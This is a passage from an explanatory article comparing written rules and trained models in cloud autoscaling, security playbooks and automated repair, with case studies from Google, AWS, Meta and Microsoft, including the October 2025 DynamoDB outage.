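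The model then adds its safety margin. The recommender keeps a running score of how well each model's limits would have performed on this job, and the model with the best record sets the actual limit. A further penalty discourages frequent switches between models. Rzadca and colleagues compare this to a *multi-armed bandit*, the problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Autopilot's problem is much easier because the software can calculate how nearly every limit would have performed once a period is over, while a gambler learns only about the machine they played.

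People still decide much of how Autopilot behaves. Five numbers apply across all jobs: the three weights in the cost function, the penalty for switching models and the rate at which old scores decay. Google tuned them by trying many combinations on saved records from representative jobs. Engineers then looked at the jobs with unusually bad results and, where they found the behaviour unacceptable, gave those jobs more weight in the next round of tuning. Autopilot also does not learn across jobs, so what it learns about one mail server does not affect how it treats another.

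This is probably Level 2 on Poretschkin and Naeven's scale, where software uses data to choose among options that people listed. It is also adaptive in the strict sense, since the same recent measurements can produce a different limit after a different model takes over. But it can learn only a narrow range of things, and neither recommender models what a job does. In one incident on a job with manual limits, a new release leaked memory. Monitoring began paging engineers at about 17:30, and the on-call engineer managed to raise the limit only at 19:30. Autopilot would have raised it automatically and given engineers more time to find the leak, but it would not have found the leak for them.

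### How much the learning added

Rzadca and colleagues compared four groups of 5,000 jobs over a month. They measured a job's daily slack as the share of its memory limit left unused at its 95th-percentile usage that day. They counted a day as a serious loss for a job if at least five of its tasks were killed, or at least a seventh of them if that was more.

| How the limit was set | Mean slack | Memory kills per task per day | Job-days with serious losses |
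|---|---|---|---|
| Manually, hard limit | 60% | 0.069 | 807 |
| Manually, soft limit | 46% | 0.019 | 994 |
| Moving window | 31% | 0.002 | 131 |
| Machine learning | 23% | 0.013 | 98 |

Autopilot's moving-window rule accounts for most of the improvement over manual limits. Compared with manual hard limits, machine learning achieves an improvement of 37 percentage points, and the moving window achieves 29, or 78% as much. Manual soft limits are the fairer baseline, because Autopilot gives all its jobs soft limits. Against that baseline, machine learning achieves an improvement of 23 points and the moving window 15, or 65% as much.

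The further eight-point gain from machine learning is still worthwhile. At these averages, a job that uses 10 gigabytes would have a limit of about 18.5 gigabytes under manual soft limits, 14.5 under the moving window and 13 under machine learning. At Google's scale, saving 1.5 of every 14.5 gigabytes amounts to many machines, and by 2020 Autopilot handled jobs accounting for over 48% of the company's use.

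Some of that saving came from taking more risk. The learned method had more than six times as many memory kills per task as the moving window. Google intended this, since many jobs can lose a task now and then without users noticing. The learned method also had fewer days with serious losses, and its kills were less concentrated, with 46% of affected jobs having just one in the month, compared with 28% under the moving window. But a moving window with a smaller margin would also have had less slack and more kills, so better prediction doesn't account for all eight points.

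The larger problem is that Google did not assign jobs to the four groups at random. Owners of large jobs had to opt in to Autopilot, and some may have kept manual limits because Autopilot had trouble with their jobs. Small jobs got Autopilot by default. Autopilot chose between its recommenders partly by how well a job could tolerate out-of-memory kills, and owners could override the choice. The jobs under the moving window may therefore have been harder or easier to predict than those under machine learning, so the 65% and 78% figures could be too high or too low. Google ran randomised tests only on small groups of jobs.

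A second sample consists of 500 jobs that moved to Autopilot in the same month, each compared with its own past. Mean slack fell from 75% in the month before the move to 20% in the month after, and the improvement lasted through the following month. Unused memory fell from the equivalent of 1,870 machines to 162, and the number of job-days with any memory kill fell from 348 to 48. Differences between jobs that use Autopilot and jobs that don't can't explain these changes, although the sample includes only jobs that migrated successfully.

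These 500 jobs are strong evidence that Autopilot works. They provide almost no evidence about whether it needs machine learning, because nearly all of them moved directly from manual hard limits to the machine-learning recommender. The best evidence on that is still the comparison between groups, though the split between them is uncertain. Google also tried more advanced forecasting in early experiments and found that the vast majority of jobs didn't need it, because memory use changed slowly enough from day to day for a simple moving window to track it.

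### Learned autoscalers against better rules

Many researchers have since tried *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns from rewards which actions work best. Most of their papers report large gains over a rule, but the result depends heavily on the rule used for comparison. In *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) retested an influential learned autoscaler by Rossi and colleagues. They gave it measurements that were ten seconds out of date, as monitoring data often is, and compared it with the threshold rule that came with its simulator. The learned autoscaler's penalty score, which combined penalties chosen by its designers, was 965 units lower than the rule's.

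They then replaced the threshold rule with an equivalent of the Kubernetes autoscaler, including its 10% tolerance and five-minute delay, and changed nothing else. The learned autoscaler's advantage with stale data fell to 23 units. The simulator's own rule had reacted to stale data by swinging between the minimum and maximum number of copies, with load repeatedly reaching about three times capacity, while the Kubernetes rule stayed steady. The Kubernetes rule was also cheaper than the learned autoscaler in the other three conditions: normal operation, a workload with some very long requests, and deliberately corrupted inputs to the learned system. Across eight configurations of the Kubernetes rule, the learned autoscaler's advantage with stale data never exceeded 62 units, and it disappeared when the target load was 60% or more.

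Khilji and colleagues also found evidence in favour of learning when they tested Decima, a learned scheduler for jobs made up of many interdependent steps. Decima's developers reported a 21% advantage over tuned rules, which can't be checked with the code they released. Against the best rule in that code, the margin was 3%. But when Khilji and colleagues wrote a stronger scheduler, which gives priority to the job with the least work left, Decima beat it in all four conditions. Ordering thousands of linked steps is more complicated than choosing how many copies to run, so a written rule may leave more room for improvement there. All of these tests ran in simulators that leave out much of what goes wrong on real machines, such as programs slowing each other down.

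Other recent results are more favourable to learned autoscalers but come from narrow tests. In *KIS-S* (2025), a reinforcement-learning autoscaler trained in simulation consistently beat the Kubernetes rule. It did best when load rose steadily or followed a regular cycle, and less well with spikes and random changes. The prototype ran on one machine with one graphics processor. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a review, describes a system using a neural-network forecast, which improved response time by 28% and halved the scaling delay compared with the Kubernetes rule, but the test covered only simple measures such as processor load. Such figures are hard to combine into an overall estimate because, according to *ScaleBench* (2026), simulation is still widespread in this research, and studies that use real clusters set up their autoscalers in very different ways.

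The best recent evidence from production is about forecasting. *Online Prediction System for Proactive Autoscaling* (Gao, Poghosyan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta predicts demand for its services half an hour ahead. The system takes the last four days of traffic, separates out the daily cycle and the trend, and fits a linear regression to ten measures of how the remainder has been changing. It discards the model after one prediction and fits a new one for the next half-hour. This makes the system adaptive in the strict sense, even though linear regression is one of the simplest kinds of trained model.

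Meta compared seven versions on traffic from nine services. The existing production version, which fitted a polynomial curve and then a regression, was off by 8.21% on average. The daily cycle and trend alone did almost as well, at 8.30%. Adding the regression to them reduced the error to 6.68%. Replacing the regression's hand-picked inputs with features from a neural network gave a smaller improvement, to 7.23%.

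This was a hard test for a neural network, because each service had only 192 data points, a fifth of them reserved for testing. A network trained on thousands of services at once might do better. Meta also didn't include the simplest forecast among the seven it compared, which assumes that the next half-hour will be like the last, so the results don't show how much any of the models improves on that assumption.

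Gao and colleagues estimate that Meta's system saves 118,000 servers daily in production, with efficiency 3.6–4.3% better than under the earlier polynomial forecasts. Meta has run this system for years, so Khilji and colleagues' description of production control as "reactive and hand-tuned" is too broad. The system is consistent with their narrower claim that reinforcement learning hasn't reached production at scale.

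Meta's autoscaler still uses written rules to turn the model's forecast into an action. It adds a buffer equal to the model's typical error multiplied by a safety factor that people set for each service. With a forecast of 1,000 requests per second, a typical error of 40 and a factor of 2, it would provide for 1,080. Early on, the system sometimes cut capacity too quickly in quiet periods and risked running short when traffic returned. Meta's engineers then limited how fast capacity can fall, and found that 5% per half-hour worked well. At that limit, a service on 1,000 servers can lose at most 50 in half an hour, however low the forecast.

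### What the platforms do by default

The large platforms offer learned forecasts but don't use them unless a customer asks for them. In Kubernetes, the horizontal autoscaler follows a formula, and the vertical autoscaler uses statistics over a moving window. Autopilot has two methods, and only the written rule spread to Kubernetes. Rzadca and colleagues write that Autopilot's moving window directly inspired the vertical autoscaler.

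Google Cloud's autoscaler normally provides enough machines for the highest load in a recent period (Google Cloud, *Understand autoscaler decisions*). Prediction is off by default, with the predictive method set to "NONE" (Google Cloud, *Compute Engine v1 API*). If customers turn it on, the autoscaler looks for daily and weekly patterns and adds machines ahead of expected demand.

AWS is more cautious even after a customer has set up prediction. It forecasts demand with a combination of machine-learning models, which it built with data from the customer's own servers and billions of other data points. It recommends predictive scaling for demand that changes quickly but in a recurring pattern, and for servers that are slow to start. According to AWS's *API PredictiveScalingConfiguration*, the default mode is "ForecastOnly", in which the software publishes predictions but changes nothing. The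 customer can compare these predictions with what happened before letting them take effect. Even then, according to AWS's *How predictive scaling works*, the forecast can add servers but not remove them, so a forecast that is too low can't shut down servers that are already handling traffic, though one that is too high still costs the customer money.

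## Repair scripts and security playbooks

Schedulers and autoscalers make the same kind of decision repeatedly, whereas repair scripts and security playbooks carry out a sequence of different actions, each of which can depend on the result of the one before. People write these sequences in advance, so they are fixed scripts even when they have dozens of branches.

### A phishing playbook, step by step

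Suppose an employee receives an email that appears to come from payroll, with a link and an attached spreadsheet, and forwards it to their company's mailbox for suspicious messages. Its arrival there triggers the playbook. Splunk's *Playbook Series* describes a commercial phishing playbook that starts the same way and then runs 15 automated steps.

Next, the software extracts the link, the sender's address and the attachment, and checks them against a threat-intelligence service, which keeps records of known malicious files and websites. It also opens the attachment in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer where a harmful file can't do damage, and records what happens. Splunk's playbook then searches the company's other computers for copies of the file.

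In the phishing playbook that Palo Alto Networks describes, the response branches on whether the look-ups found anything malicious. A simple version of that branch could look like this:

```
if file_verdict == "malicious" or link_verdict == "malicious":
    delete the email from every mailbox
    if someone opened the file:
        ask an analyst: "Isolate this person's computer?"
        if the analyst approves:
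            isolate the computer
    write a ticket and mark it "incident"
else:
    write a ticket and mark it "closed, harmless"
```

At an *approval gate*, the playbook asks an analyst a question and waits for the answer. D3 Security, which sells SOAR software, suggests letting the software stop a malicious process by itself but requiring approval before it isolates a machine, in case the machine is critical. D3's playbook can also disable the employee's account and end any open sessions, since an attacker who has already logged in may stay logged in after the account is disabled.

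The last step is to record what the playbook found and did in a *ticket*. The next analyst relies on this record, and a regulator may too. *From Legacy to Standard* (2025), a study of converting older playbooks, notes that EU data protection law requires organisations to keep detailed records of how they responded to a breach of personal data.

The threat-intelligence service may use a trained model to reach its verdict, but the branch and the actions are written rules.

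CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations) is a standard format for playbooks that software can read. The standards body OASIS published the current version, *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, in November 2023. A branch in a CACAO playbook is an "if-condition" step, which contains a test, the step to run if the test is true and, optionally, the step to run if it is false. An action can be a command for a machine or a "manual" command for a person. One example of a manual command is to disconnect a machine from the network and call the person on duty. Authors can sign a playbook digitally, and each version carries the time of its last change, so an organisation can check whose playbook it is running and which version.

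OASIS expects most shared playbooks, even in a common format, to need changes before another organisation can use them, because security teams use different products. Each step needs a working connection to a particular firewall, mail server or ticket system, and someone has to update that connection whenever the product's interface changes. *CCR* (2026), which proposes a shared registry of such connections, warns that this work can become a major bottleneck in large or mixed environments.

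### A repair script for a server

Cloud repair scripts have a similar structure. Take a website that runs on ten servers behind a *load balancer*, which spreads visitors' requests among them. Each server regularly receives a health check, a test request that it should answer within two seconds. When a server fails three checks in a row, the script does the following:

1. It counts the other healthy servers. If there are fewer than eight, it pages an engineer and stops.
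2. It *drains* the faulty server by telling the load balancer to send it no new requests, then waits up to five minutes for the existing ones to finish.
3. It restarts the server.
4. It repeats the health check every ten seconds.
5. After three passes in a row, it puts the server back into service. If that hasn't happened within ten minutes, it leaves the server out and pages an engineer.

Restarting before draining would cut off every visitor whose request was in progress. The count in the first step limits the damage if restarting is the wrong fix. For example, if a database shared by all ten servers fails, all ten will fail their health checks, but restarting them won't help. Without the count, the script could take the whole site out of service.

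### What officials recommend

In May 2025, Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) published *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* with CISA, its American counterpart, and other partner agencies. The guidance lists quarantining a system, blocking network traffic and revoking credentials among the responses that SOAR can automate. According to the agencies, the main benefits are that playbooks can match the speed of attackers who automate their own work and that they free staff for more complex problems.

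The agencies also say that SOAR will never replace human incident responders. A badly configured platform may misclassify ordinary behaviour as an attack and disrupt the organisation's services. In a version for executives, ASD's ACSC adds that automated actions shouldn't hinder the people handling an incident, and that SOAR is not a "set and forget" tool.

The agencies therefore advise organisations to make sure their SIEM, the central store of security records, produces accurate alerts before they buy SOAR. They consider SOAR usually unsuitable for an organisation without an experienced security team. Security staff, platform engineers, developers and lawyers may all need to help decide what to automate, and the organisation should then test the automation with regular exercises. The guidance mentions that SOAR products can use machine learning to detect abnormal behaviour, but the response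 comes from playbooks.

### Six SOAR products in a Navy test

Few experiments have tested this expert advice. Bridges and colleagues at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory found no earlier hands-on study when they compared six commercial SOAR tools. The US Navy funded the test as a competition with a $750,000 prize, on condition that the tools remain anonymous.

The researchers built a small company network of about 50 virtual machines, with a full set of security products that recorded about 100,000 events an hour. Each vendor received the written procedures in advance and had 13 working days to prepare, the last seven with access to the network. The 24 participants were 21 Navy analysts from four SOCs and three laboratory staff. They spent more than 200 hours on investigations over 68 tests. In each test, one person used either one tool or the manual baseline.

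Participants investigated alerts about network intrusions, sorted suspicious files, examined the malicious ones more closely and wrote reports on suspicious machines. A script recorded how long each investigation took and which window was active. The researchers scored each ticket for accuracy and completeness against the written procedure.

Four of the six tools reduced both investigation time and the number of times analysts had to switch windows. The other two made no difference to investigation time. The gain was largest for sorting suspicious files. An analyst working by hand took about 15 minutes to retrieve a file, submit it to VirusTotal (a website that combines the verdicts of many antivirus products) and label it according to the score. With SOAR, the task was almost instantaneous because the tools could automate every step.

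However, tickets from all six tools scored worse than tickets written by hand. The tools filled in some fields in one investigation and left them blank in the next. Bridges and colleagues think better configuration and training would probably fix this, which is plausible given how little time the vendors had. But an analyst who trusts an automatic ticket may not notice what is missing. The researchers judged investigations by ticket quality, so the poor tickets also prevented them from finding out whether SOAR helps junior analysts work at a senior level.

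Before the test, analysts wanted automation more than any other feature. After using the tools, several worried about having too much of it, and one wanted a person to review every ticket before it closed. The three senior analysts who tried all the tools concluded that SOAR can automate too much. They preferred playbooks that gather evidence and then prompt a person at steps that need judgement. Users' ratings also didn't match the tools' performance. The tool they liked best had mediocre investigation times and produced poor tickets, and the fastest tool got middling ratings.

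The researchers also cut off the internet connection and started a malware investigation. Only one of the six tools completed its ticket and warned which queries had failed. Three stalled partway through, one of them without an error message. Another finished but produced a wrong result, and the last, which ran in the cloud, couldn't start its playbook.

Only six of the 68 tests were done without a SOAR tool, which weakens the comparison with manual work. Most participants tried two or three tools, so they may have improved with practice. The speed-up in sorting files is still convincing, because the tools replaced a series of manual steps with a few automatic queries, but the averages across all tasks are weaker evidence.

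### Playbooks written in under an hour

The Oak Ridge vendors received complete procedures to automate. In *How Ready is Your Ready?*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2022) studied how well security staff write such procedures. They asked 12 employees of two organisations to write two playbooks each, one for an attacker who repeatedly guesses passwords and one for an attacker who uses stolen credentials. Each participant used two published frameworks, one from NIST's 2012 incident guide and one called IACD, which emphasises automation and produces a flow chart. Participants took an average of 42 minutes to write a playbook with the NIST framework and 33 minutes with IACD.

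Three outside experts judged 11 of the 24 playbooks too thin to use in a real incident. Many left out who to contact or how to check that an alert was real. One put the steps in an order that could lose evidence needed later. Four relied too heavily on automation. Several of the playbooks disabled accounts automatically during a password-guessing attack, which could lock out the administrators who have to stop it.

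One of the organisations then adopted two of the highest-scoring playbooks, and the researchers arranged three surprise exercises in which a trusted employee played the attacker. In the first, two experienced employees noticed the attack within 12 minutes and traced it within another hour. They mostly credited their own experience, and one said looking at the playbook had slowed them down. A junior technician with the same playbook missed the alert at least 19 times and noticed the attack only after 14 days. In the second exercise, an experienced employee resolved the incident in 65 minutes. The junior technician still hadn't recognised the attack after 11 days, when the researchers ended the exercise.

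Staff then added exact commands, click-by-click instructions, a table of contents and lists of whom to inform. The organisation also encouraged junior staff to ask senior colleagues for help. In the third exercise, two junior technicians resolved the incident in 90 and 104 minutes, within the researchers' limit of 140. The detailed instructions probably helped, but the mentoring began at the same time, and one of the technicians had already faced the same type of attack. The field trial included only five people, so its results can't separate these effects.

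People carried out these playbooks, and the experienced ones filled the gaps from memory. Software lacks that experience, so it needs a more complete procedure than an expert does.

### How scripts fail

Even a complete procedure covers only the situations its writers anticipated. A phishing playbook that relies on lists of known malicious sites will miss a site an attacker registered that morning. A rule that blocks the source address of an attack can also block innocent users. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) warns of this risk on networks where users share addresses or periodically receive new ones.

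AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a safeguard that didn't cover one kind of failure. Engineers had designed the AWS Support Center to bypass a system that supplies account information if that system's responses were unsuccessful. In October 2025, the system returned invalid responses instead, so the bypass didn't apply and legitimate customers couldn't open support cases.

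Scripts also fail when the format of their data changes. Suppose the threat-intelligence service in the phishing example renames its "verdict" field to "classification". The playbook no longer finds a verdict, and because a missing value is not equal to "malicious", it takes the "else" branch and closes a dangerous email as harmless. The same can happen if the service is offline. Whoever writes the playbook can prevent both errors by anticipating missing verdicts and adding a third branch that sends those emails to an analyst.

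Tines' *Phishing response workflow* describes playbooks that run on time and close cases while threats get through. Tines sells automation software, but its main example is easy to check. Microsoft scheduled the shutdown of Exchange Web Services, an interface that some playbooks use to find and delete emails, to begin in October 2026 and finish by April 2027. Any playbook that still depends on the interface will stop working properly. The Australian guidance describes a related problem, in which a failed query returns no report and staff assume there was nothing to report.

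Two scripts can each work correctly alone but conflict when both run. For example, one script might pause idle servers at night to save money, while another restarts any server that stops responding. They would pause and restart the same servers until morning, and testing each script separately would not reveal the fault.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

A fault of this kind caused one of the largest cloud failures of 2025. The failure began in the system that manages addresses for DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's directory that turns names into addresses. AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for services like DynamoDB and updates them automatically as machines fail or new capacity is added.

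The DNS automation has two parts. A Planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists the load balancers that should receive traffic and how much each should get. Three independent programs called Enactors put the plans into effect, so the loss of one or two doesn't stop the updates. On the night of October 19, two of the Enactors, here called A and B, interfered with each other:

1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, which it was, and began to apply it. Unusual delays then held it up.
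2. The Planner kept producing newer plans. Enactor B picked up one of them and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. Enactor B started its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At the same time, Enactor A reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check from the first step was now out of date.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in force. This removed every address for DynamoDB in the region and left the system in a state where no Enactor could apply another plan.

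Checking a plan's age before applying it and deleting old plans are both sensible. The failure came from the delay between the check and the change, which was normally too short to matter. A second check just before each change, or a rule against deleting the plan in use, would probably have prevented this particular failure.

DynamoDB became unreachable at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers identified the cause within 50 minutes and had restored the DNS records by 2:25 a.m., but by then the outage had disrupted other automation. The system that manages AWS's rental servers holds a temporary *lease* on each physical machine and needs DynamoDB to keep the leases current. Many had expired. When DynamoDB returned, the system had so many leases to renew that attempts timed out before they could finish, and retries added to the queue. AWS had no established recovery procedure for this. At 4:14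 a.m. engineers began limiting new work and restarting parts of the system, which had renewed all the leases by 5:28 a.m.

New servers could now start, but a backlog delayed their network settings. Automatic health checks on AWS's load balancers began to fail even where the equipment was healthy. The software removed equipment from service, put it back when the next check passed, and then removed it again. The extra work slowed the health checks, which triggered another safeguard that took more capacity out of service. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic failover, and the healthy equipment came back into use.

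Repair automation also prolonged the outage for some users of Redshift, AWS's data warehouse. When the credentials on a Redshift machine expire, software replaces the machine with a new one. New machines couldn't start, so the replacements stalled and left customers unable to query their data. AWS finished restoring these systems at 4:05 a.m. on October 21, more than a day after the original fault.

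The network monitoring company ThousandEyes measured a disruption of more than 15 hours that affected Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat, among other services (*AWS Outage Analysis*, 2025). AWS does not describe a trained model playing any part in the failure. Written rules were enough to cause it, and engineers had to intervene several times to end it.

AWS disabled the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also announced a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail, which serves the same purpose as the count of healthy servers in the repair script above.

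### Are playbooks finished?

Some vendors argue that fixed playbooks are obsolete. Torq's *SOAR is Dead. Here's What Replaces It in 2026* contends that static playbooks and implementations that take 12 to 18 months can't keep up with attacks at machine speed, and offers AI agents instead. *Why SOAR Implementations Fail (And How to Actually Use Them)* (Martin, 2026) reports that Gartner rated SOAR "obsolete before plateau" in 2024. But Martin, who writes for a rival vendor, calls the "SOAR is dead" claim lazy and notes that most SOCs still run the technology. Torq also promises that customers' proven workflows will run on its new platform, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that playbooks are obsolete.

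The criticism about speed combines the time it takes to run a playbook with the time it takes to build one. Playbooks run quickly, as the Oak Ridge test showed with suspicious files. The criticism is stronger when applied to building and maintaining them. Most of the Oak Ridge vendors needed only two to four hours to customise their tools, but they had a small network and a handful of procedures that someone else had written. In the Stevens field trial, one employee built the new alert dashboard in an hour, but purchasing and approvals had already taken three weeks. An AI product might face similar delays.

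Playbooks also give consistent results. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on incident response, observes that standard procedures lead different analysts to respond in similar ways, but can also stop them from acting when an incident calls for a different response. This consistency is useful for common alerts with a known response, but can be a handicap against a new kind of attack. In that case, an agent that investigates for itself has more to offer, and it can call existing playbooks as tools.

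A team can also read a playbook before it runs. The experts in the Stevens study found missing steps, a wrong order and risky account lockouts this way. A manager can remove a dangerous action or put an approval gate in front of it, and know that the playbook contains no other route to that action. Reading is less useful for predicting how well a playbook will perform. At Oak Ridge, the tools whose playbooks seemed best configured at installation tended to do worse on efficiency. Reading can also miss timing faults, like the one at AWS, where the age check and the clean-up each looked reasonable alone.

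## Trained models that trigger or select a fixed action

A playbook uses tests that people wrote to choose its actions. Many products replace one of those tests with a trained model and leave the actions unchanged. For example, the model in a spam filter determines whether an email goes to quarantine, but it can't create a new kind of response. Other models also select which action to take from a short list that engineers wrote.

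### When a score should trigger an action

Suppose a model estimates a probability *p* that an attacker has taken over an employee's account. The software can disable the account or leave it alone. Disabling it wrongly costs *C_false* in lost work, and leaving a real attacker alone costs *C_miss*. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected costs are:

disable: (1 − *p*) × *C_false*

leave alone: *p* × *C_miss*

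Disabling the account is the cheaper choice when the first figure is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

*p* > *C_false* ÷ (*C_false* + *C_miss*)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the theory behind this threshold for any decision in which different mistakes have different costs. If wrongly disabling an account costs $500 and missing an attacker costs $9,500, the software should disable the account whenever the probability that an attacker is using it is above 5%. If the account runs the company's payments and wrongly disabling it costs $28,500, the threshold rises to 75%.

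Most SOCs can also ask an analyst. Suppose that costs $50 and the analyst is always right. For the ordinary account, acting without asking then makes sense only if the expected cost of a mistake, (1 − *p*) × $500, is below $50, so *p* must exceed 90%. Between about 0.5% and 90%, asking is cheaper. But if an attack does another $2,000 of damage while the alert waits for the analyst, the upper threshold falls to 18%. This is a good reason to automate the response to fast attacks such as ransomware first.

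### Why most alarms are false

The formula requires an accurate probability, and people often overestimate it because they forget how rare attacks are. Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts, of which 10 are real attacks, and a model flags 95% of the real attacks and 1% of the harmless alerts. On average, it flags 9.5 attacks and about 100 harmless alerts. If software disabled an account for every flag, under 9% of its actions would be right.

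At the ordinary account's costs, acting would still be worthwhile under the formula, since 9% is above the 5% threshold. The 100 mistakes would cost about $50,000, and stopping 9.5 attacks would save about $90,000. But a team that had to restore ten accounts for every attack it stopped would probably switch the automation off, and the $500 cost per mistake doesn't include that risk.

Catching more attacks barely helps. Even if a model flagged all ten, only 9% of its alarms would be real attacks. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that figure to 49%, and reaching 99% would take a rate of about one in 100,000. Axelsson reached the same conclusion in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* in 2000, that the false-alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detector. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies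 as a middle course between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all, which makes the detector useless.

### Automatic attack disruption

Automatic attack disruption, a feature of Microsoft's Defender security suite, acts without waiting for an analyst. According to Microsoft, it links signals from email, accounts, devices and cloud applications into a single incident, then identifies the accounts and machines that the attacker controls and contains them. Its models include decision trees, neural networks and small language models.

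Linking signals directly addresses the base-rate problem. Suppose the SOC in the example acts only when a second detector, with the same error rates, also flags the alert. If the two detectors make mistakes independently, about 9 attacks and one harmless alert remain, so 90% of actions are right. A third such detector raises this to 99.9%, and the software still catches 86% of attacks. The real gain is smaller because real detectors share some of their mistakes. For example, an administrator who copies files to many machines at night may set off all three.

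Microsoft keeps containment actions at a confidence of 99% or higher, measured on production data, where confidence means *precision*, the share of a detector's hits that are real attacks. Microsoft first runs new detectors in an audit mode, then begins a staged release of those that meet its standard. Precision doesn't count missed attacks, so a detector could reach 99% while missing most of them. Microsoft uses machine-learning outputs and expert review to decide which hits count as real. If the models behind those outputs make the same mistakes as the detector, the measured precision will be too high.

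People chose the possible actions in advance. The software can cut a device off from the network, disable an account, or stop a suspicious account from reaching other protected machines while leaving it active elsewhere. Security staff can undo any of these actions. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains that they can release a contained account or device from the incident graph. Because easy reversal limits the harm from a wrong action, it makes sense to act with less certainty.

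Customers can also exempt particular accounts, devices and addresses. Microsoft advises against this because it weakens the protection. This is sound advice for most machines, but the cost formula supports an exemption for a machine whose isolation would stop a factory.

### Guided response

Another part of Defender recommends a verdict and a response but leaves the decision to the analyst. Freitas and Gharib (2024) describe this system in *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security*. They argue that full automation is often impractical because it needs very high confidence, such as 99%, to avoid disabling critical systems by mistake.

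It uses random forests, which combine the votes of hundreds of decision trees. One model classifies each incident as a real attack, a false alarm or "benign positive", an informational alert with no threat behind it. Another recommends containing a user, isolating a machine or stopping a virtual machine. Both retrain every week on past decisions by customers' analysts, so the system is adaptive in the strict sense even though its three possible actions stay the same.

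The system offers a verdict on only 41% of incidents, because its threshold is set high enough to make 90% of its recommendations right. Attacks are also far more common here than in the example of 10,000 alerts. Across 12 regions, analysts had labelled 19% of the graded incidents as real attacks. That share is high partly because analysts don't grade every incident.

Microsoft publicly released a sample of this data as GUIDE, which contains a million incidents from 6,100 organisations. In tests on the region that GUIDE comes from, the model put 220 of 1,149 real attacks, or 19%, in one of the two harmless categories. Freitas and Gharib call such mistakes rare, at 2.4%, but that figure is a share of all incidents. The confidence threshold should keep analysts from seeing some of these mistakes, but software that closed every incident the model classified as harmless would have closed all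 220 of these attacks.

The action model has 99% precision, but it was trained only on alerts that an analyst had responded to, and analysts take no action on most alerts. The 99% therefore measures how well the model picks among three responses once someone has decided to respond. Before letting the model act alone, a company would also need to know how often it recommends isolating a machine that should stay connected.

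### Narya's choice among repairs

Cloud operators have gone further and let a model choose the action. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya, which Microsoft built for its cloud, Azure. Each Azure server runs several *virtual machines*, the software-defined computers that customers rent. Narya predicted which servers would soon fail and chose an action for each.

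Before Narya, Azure applied the same written plan to every server that looked likely to fail. The plan blocked new virtual machines from the server and tried to move the existing ones elsewhere without stopping them. After seven days it forced out any that remained and sent the server for repair. This wasted healthy servers when the prediction was wrong, and it was too slow for disks that were about to fail.

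Narya predicted server failures with 51 written rules and a trained model, which flagged a server if it estimated the chance of failure at above 50%. Overall, 79% of flagged servers were failing, and Narya caught 51% of the failures it was looking for. Moving a virtual machine usually causes only a brief pause, so a false alarm does much less harm than it would in disabling accounts, where a precision of 79% would be far too low.

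For each type of predicted failure, engineers listed the permitted actions, including doing nothing, avoiding the server when placing new work, restarting its operating system while preserving the virtual machines, and moving the virtual machines away. After moving them, Narya could send the server for repair or return it to service. It then counted how many virtual machines were interrupted over the next 10 to 30 days.

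Narya learned from those counts in two ways. In an *A/B test*, it assigned flagged servers to the actions at random until one action was clearly better, and then used that action for every flagged server. The other method was a multi-armed bandit. Unlike Autopilot, Narya could measure only the result of the action it took, so it had to keep trying the others.

The bandit used *Thompson sampling*, which picks each action with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best one. Suppose moving virtual machines has led to 50 interruptions on 100 servers, and restarting has led to 4 on 10. Restarting has the lower average, but because ten servers are weak evidence, the bandit would choose it only about 64% of the time under Narya's formula. If restarting kept the same average over 100 servers, that would rise to about 85%. Narya also gave old results less weight so that its choices could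 adapt when Azure changed.

### What the experiments found

In March 2020, Narya reduced interruptions by an estimated 26% compared with the old plan. Always choosing the best available action would have reduced them by 35%, so Narya achieved about three-quarters of the possible gain. The old plan also acted on predicted failures, so the comparison is a fair test of the choice of action. Much of the gain came from A/B tests, so the bandit was not essential to it. Levy and colleagues estimate that replacing the A/B tests then running with bandits would have cut interruptions by a further 14%.

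The engineers had expected the special restart to help with disk-controller errors, but it failed on all 51 servers where Narya tried it, because they didn't meet its conditions. For another fault, doing nothing looked best until late March 2020, when moving the virtual machines became the better choice. The bandit switched to moving them, although the engineers never found out what had changed.

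Learning can end in a written rule, as it did for one storage error at Microsoft. The old plan sent affected servers for repair, but an A/B test found it better to return them to service. Microsoft then made that the action for every server with the error, and no model chose the action from then on. The change cut interruptions from the error by half.

People also limited the bandit by barring some actions for some faults, capping the number of servers that Narya could take out of use, and setting a minimum and maximum probability for each action. In simulations of the disk-controller case without these safeguards, the bandit settled early on a single action in 27% of runs, sometimes the worst one.

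Narya still made mistakes in production. Outdated prediction rules sometimes flagged many servers at once. The count of interruptions also left out some harm to customers, so Microsoft began to monitor support tickets as well.

### After Narya

A drawback of randomised tests is that some customers' servers get the worse repair. *Deoxys* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft system that learns from past records instead. It handles servers that have already stopped responding, and chooses between rebooting the server and moving its virtual machines to another one.

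If the old rule moved virtual machines mainly off badly damaged servers, past records will make moving them look like a worse choice than it is. Deoxys uses statistical methods that account for such differences between servers when estimating the effect of each action. It uses a fixed policy when its estimate is too uncertain, and it moves the virtual machines if a server keeps failing. Engineers can also extract simple if-then rules from it to see why it makes its choices.

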